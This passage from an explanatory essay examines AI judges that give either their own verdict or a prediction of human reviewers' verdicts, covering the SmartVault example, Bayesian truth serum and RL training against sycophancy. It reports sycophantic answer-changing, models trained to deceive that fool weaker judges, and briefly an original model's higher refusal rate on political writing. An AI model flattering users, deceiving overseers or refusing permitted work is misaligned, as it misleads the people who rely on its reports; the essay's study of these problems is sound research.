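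On political writing, the original model was more even-handed than any of the trained ones, though it refused more often (8.7%, compared with 0.5% for the model trained with correct labels). Harris and colleagues reply that the original model was never trained on the biased data, so its results can't show whether a model can recover from such data. That is fair, but the method still only limited the damage from bad feedback and didn't produce a better writer than the original model. They also caution that the grader may have favoured text in the style of a related Claude model, which wrote the training articles.

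### Whose verdict is it?

Nobody can collect a verdict from an ideal evaluator, such as a cook who knows everything relevant and never makes a mistake. A developer can compare a prediction about the real home cook with the cook's choice, and can even give the cook more time or an explanation and compare again. For the ideal cook, the developer has no label to compare with and the judge has to rely on its own beliefs, so its "prediction" may be its own judgment.

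How strong this objection is depends on what the judge idealises. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* separates a person's answer into two parts, which can be written as:

> ideal answer = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *ω*))

Here *q* is the question and *ω* is what the person observes. P(*s* | *ω*) represents the beliefs about the world that a perfect reasoner would form from those observations, and Answer turns those beliefs into a reply as the person would. This idealised human reasons without error but still sees only the footage, so misleading footage could fool them.

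To correct that, the judge has to replace the person's beliefs with its own, but the Answer part can remain human. A fully informed cook would know that the claim about salt is false but might still choose answer B for its cooking tips, even if the judge would choose A. The ideal verdict can therefore differ from the judge's own on a matter of taste. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal is not a matter of taste, so the ideal human's verdict is whatever the judge believes.

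Harris and colleagues address a version of this objection. A model might treat a label only as a clue to how real evaluators behaved, in which case a description of an evaluator who never existed would mean little to it. They expect models to take such descriptions at face value to some extent, but say they are uncertain. They also concede that the descriptions will be imperfect, but reply that describing the flaws in one's feedback is easier than giving feedback without flaws. This seems right for known flaws such as suggestibility, but is less convincing for flaws that nobody has noticed.

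Developers can test part of a judge's claim to predict what better-informed reviewers would decide. They can have the judge predict how reviewers would change their verdicts after reading an explanation, then show reviewers the explanation and compare the results. A judge that predicts these changes well has learned something about people and is not just presenting its own opinion as theirs. But two judges could pass every such test and still make different predictions about an evaluator who knows things that no reviewer can learn.

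The name can also mislead readers, because "A fully informed reviewer would choose A" sounds like a human endorsement, although no human gave one. A developer who reports such a verdict should say that the facts behind it came from the model.

### The case for predicting actual people

A model's own judgment is worth having only if its beliefs and priorities are good. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so disallows a goal that they correctly reported as onside. The decision is honest but wrong, and a direct translator would pass on a model's mistakes in the same way. The judge that called a failed objection "devastating" when experts rated it near zero may have been giving its honest view.

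A judge's values are also a reason for caution, because it could have every relevant fact and still give too much weight to novelty or too little to safety. Its own verdict would then reflect those priorities, and its prediction of an ideal human's verdict might too if it attributes them to any wise person.

A prediction about actual people is easier to check, because the developer can hold back some of their verdicts, measure how often the judge matches them, and ask the same people about new cases. Evans and colleagues argue more broadly for imitating people's careful decisions. They suggest that a system making thousands of such judgments per second could be extremely capable and still understandable to people. They did not test this, and their attempt to predict careful judgments had limited success.

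These checks show only that the judge predicts people correctly. In the SmartVault example, people who watched the footage would confirm every false report that the diamond was safe.

Suppose people judge ordinary items correctly 95% of the time but get only 20% right when an item has a hidden fault, and one item in ten has one. A judge that predicts their verdicts perfectly is right 87.5% of the time. A judge that gives its own verdict and is right 85% of the time on both kinds of item is slightly less accurate overall, but it misses 15% of the hidden faults instead of 80%. The predictor might be the better choice for ranking essays, but it would be a poor choice for guarding a diamond.

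The developer can't measure the second judge's 85% on faults that nobody can see. Planting faults and recording them would give an estimate, but only for the kinds of fault that people know how to plant, even with help.

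## Asking both questions and comparing the answers

A developer can ask an AI judge for both its own verdict and its prediction of a human reviewer's. This takes one extra query, and the developer can then score each answer against the right kind of label. The developer can also pick out the items on which the two answers differ, where the judge is predicting that the reviewer will disagree with it.

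### Common sense, asked twice

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) put both questions to 35 models about 4,407 short statements, which ranged from "A ball is round" to aphorisms and political claims. In separate chats, each model answered "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Do you think most people would agree with this statement?". The study compared the answers with those of 2,046 people in the United States, who each rated 50 of the statements, for an average of about 23 human ratings per statement.

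The models' two answers differed about 10% of the time. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree, and 12 of 21 people did. Aphorisms make up 16% of the statements but 15 of the 25 on which the most models gave two different answers. Nineteen models gave two different answers to "Life is not separate from death it only seems that way."

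The table shows how often each answer matched the human majority's own view of the statement. The averages are calculated from the published figures for each model.

| Model | Own answer matched | Prediction matched | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 79.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 77.9% | +5.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4% | 77.4% | +4.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.7% | 84.0% | +3.3 |
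| GPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 75.4% | −2.9 |
| Average of all 35 | 71.3% | 72.8% | +1.5 |

For 23 of the 35 models, the prediction matched the majority more often than the model's own answer did. The average gain is small because most models nearly always gave the same answer to both questions. When two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one of them matches the majority. Across all the models, the prediction was the one that matched about 57% of the time. If GPT-5's answers also differed on 10% of the statements, its prediction matched the majority in almost nine of ten of those cases.

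That is more encouraging than the result for research proposals, where asking for a prediction made no difference on average. Most people's opinion of a saying is probably easier to predict than one researcher's opinion of a proposal.

Some of the labels are unreliable, though. If opinion on a statement were evenly divided, 12 or more of 21 people would still agree with it about a third of the time. The question also doesn't define "most people", so a model could lose points for an answer that is correct for the world as a whole.

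### Four combinations

Suppose a judge decides whether an answer to the pasta question is acceptable, and separately predicts whether the home cook would accept it. There are four possible results.

| Judge's own verdict | Predicted verdict | Example | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Three plain, correct sentences about air pressure | The answer is good and the cook will see that |
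| Reject | Accept | The friendly answer with the false claim about salt | The answer has a fault that the cook would miss |
| Accept | Reject | A correct equation with no explanation | The answer is right but no use to this reader |
| Reject | Reject | An answer that breaks off in mid-sentence | The fault is obvious to everyone |

An answer the judge rejects but expects the cook to accept deserves the most attention, because training on the cook's verdicts would reward its fault. But the judge may be wrong about the fault, so someone should check the claim about salt before overruling the cook. When the judge accepts an answer it expects the cook to reject, the prediction may be the better guide, because an explanation for home cooks has failed if they can't follow it.

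When the two verdicts match, the judge and the cook may really agree, or the judge may have projected its own view onto the cook. In the commonsense study, the two answers matched about 90% of the time, but the figures above imply that roughly a quarter of those matching answers contradicted the human majority. In those cases, the models wrongly predicted that most people shared their view.

When a judge's own verdict matches its prediction of the human verdict, only actual human verdicts can show whether people agree with the judge or the judge is projecting its view onto them. As with the excess-bias test described earlier, the cases where people disagree with the judge are the most informative.

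### Answers more popular than expected

Researchers asked people both questions long before they asked language models. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Goel (2023) explains in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* that the main part of the reward goes to answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

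Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to choose a group's answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule, as Luo and Liu (2019) state it in *Machine Truth Serum*, picks the answer that a larger share of respondents gave than respondents had predicted on average.

Suppose we ask 100 people whether a spoonful of salt will raise the boiling point of a pot of water in the mountains back to 100 °C. This is a popular myth, and 65 say yes.

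| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the 65 who say yes | 80% | 20% |
| Predicted by the 35 who say no | 70% | 30% |
| Average prediction | 76.5% | 23.5% |
| Actual share | 65% | 35% |

A majority vote would pick "yes". But "no" is 11.5 points more common than people predicted, so the surprisingly popular rule picks "no", which is correct. Under the Bayesian truth serum, the main part of the reward is:

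> ln(actual share of the answer / predicted share of the answer)

The predicted share here is a geometric mean, which is slightly lower than the ordinary average. Everyone who said no gains about 0.42 points, and everyone who said yes loses about 0.16. The second part deducts 0.01 from those who said no and 0.06 from those who said yes, because their predictions were imperfect.

The method works here because people who know the truth also know about the myth, so both groups expect "yes" to be common. It fails if informed people overestimate how many others share their knowledge. If the 35 who said no had predicted that 90% of people would say no, the average prediction for "no" would have been 44.5%, and the rule would have picked "yes".

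### Why one model is not a crowd

A developer could ask one model both questions many times and apply the same rule to its answers. The theory doesn't support this, because it assumes many people who each have some separate information. Samples from one model come from the same training and the same prompt, and differ mostly by chance. If the model has learned the myth about salt, a hundred more samples won't add evidence from a cook who has measured the temperature. Goel similarly argues that, unlike the theory's respondents, a language model doesn't make independent observations or decide strategically what to report.

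Shared errors also make a large number of samples worth much less than it seems. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that *N* attempts are worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

> effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts can count as more than 3.3. Using different models only partly solves this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes, and judges from different model families shared errors almost as much as judges from the same family.

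In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule with five open-weight models on four sets of yes-or-no questions. They took 25 answers per question from each model and also pooled all 125 answers. Neither this rule nor any of four others was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, but on the other sets it was right about as often as a guess. A developer without the correct answers couldn't know whether to follow the rule or reverse it.

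Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that, under their assumptions, the rule favours the correct answer no more strongly than a majority vote does. They suggest that capable models have too little of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in human crowds. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead blame errors that the models share. They add that the salt example depends on a minority that knows the answer and expects the majority to get it wrong, and that groups of models rarely contain such a minority.

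Related methods may suit language models better. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict what other models will answer. Training with this score as the reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when it was trained to deceive, even though the expert was about a sixtieth of its size. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

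Goel's approach needs only one model and treats that model's training text as the crowd. It divides the probability the model gives an answer after the question by the probability it gives the same answer after only a question mark, so that an answer doesn't score higher just because it is a common phrase. This raised accuracy by up to 24 points on a test of popular misconceptions, though the models were GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, both now very old.

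### Training against sycophancy

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward. They aimed to make a model stick to its own belief when a user disagrees. This is a more modest goal than finding the truth, and errors that all the samples share are less of an obstacle to it.

For each true-or-false question, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing the user's opinion and sampled 64 responses. Each response included an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The researchers scored each response with Prelec's formula, treating the 64 responses as the respondents, and trained the model toward those that scored above the group's average. The training needed no correct answers or human verdicts.

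The main model was SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, trained on 800 questions and tested on 100. Before training, adding the user's opinion changed its answer 23% of the time. After training, this fell to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the opinion fell by two percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

The results for four other small models were weaker. On the same questions, sycophancy hardly changed or fell slightly in Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. It fell significantly in Phi-3 under one of two prompts, but Mytsyk and colleagues had to use the correct answers to choose which version of that model to keep. Their automatic rule had picked a version that appeared perfectly unsycophantic because it gave the same answer with or without the user's opinion. In a separate test with repeated pushback, all five models held their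 positions longer, three of them significantly.

The reward may not work for the reason the theory gives. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, a sycophantic answer gets a lower average reward than an honest one. The proof treats each sample as a respondent with its own private signal, drawn from the model's belief. But rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward, even though that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model collapse onto a single answer.

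The prompt asked the model how many people would answer "true", but the researchers scored its prediction against the model's own 64 samples. This encourages the model to treat its own views as everyone's, a habit a developer would want to remove from a judge that predicts human verdicts.

Each experiment ran only once. Ordinary training on labelled examples cut changed answers to 1% with about an eightieth of the compute, so the truth serum makes sense mainly where correct answers are scarce. It also can't correct a false belief, so a model that believes the myth about salt would learn to defend it against a user who knows better.

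### Using the two verdicts

The simplest way to get both verdicts is to ask for them in one prompt, but the first verdict may influence the second. A judge that has just explained why the home cook would love answer B may be less likely to choose A as its own verdict. Nguyen and colleagues used separate chats to avoid this, and Baig and colleagues also asked the two questions separately in the experiment on research proposals.

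Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this precaution. They gave a range of models 16 different prompts about the same case, in tasks such as deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. A single inferred degree of belief predicted most of the strongest models' answers well, so a capable judge's own view of a factual question should be fairly stable across separate chats. But the models' beliefs changed noticeably as they reasoned, so reasoning about a reviewer could change the judge's own view before it gives its verdict.

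When the two verdicts differ, a person should look at the item. Showing the person the judge's objection immediately would spoil the test of the prediction, so a better procedure has two steps:

1. The person gives a verdict without seeing either of the judge's. This shows whether the prediction was right.
2. The person reads the judge's objection, checks it and decides again. This shows whether the judge had found a real fault.

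If the home cook first chooses B, then looks up the claim about salt and switches to A, the judge was right both times.

Checking only the items where a model's two answers differ would miss most mistakes. In the commonsense study, the models' predictions were wrong about 43% of the time when the answers differed and about 26% of the time when they matched, so disagreement is a useful warning. But because disagreement was rare, those cases contained only about a sixth of the wrong predictions. A developer should also have people check a random sample of the items where the answers match.

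Every stored verdict needs a label that says whether it is a prediction or a judgment, and a prediction's label should name the person or group whose verdict it predicts. Without labels, someone may later combine the two. If a judge gives an 80% chance that the cook will choose B but only a 10% chance that B is the better answer, the average of 45% estimates neither probability. A label based on the prompt can still mislead if the judge's training rewarded it for matching people. A verdict labeled "judgment" also may not report what the model represents as true, as a direct translator would.

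Labels matter most when readers see the verdict. Suppose a cooking site asks its judge which answer readers would prefer, then publishes the reply as "Our AI rates B the better answer". The judge answered truthfully, but the site presents a prediction of readers' taste as if the model endorsed a false claim. The model itself makes the misleading statement if the developer trains it to write "B is better" whenever it predicts that people will choose B.

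Readers often want only the prediction. Someone choosing a film has little use for a model's own taste, and "You'll probably like this" is an honest recommendation because it is clearly a prediction and implies nothing false. For the pasta question, the site could write, "Most readers will probably prefer B, but B's claim about salt is wrong."
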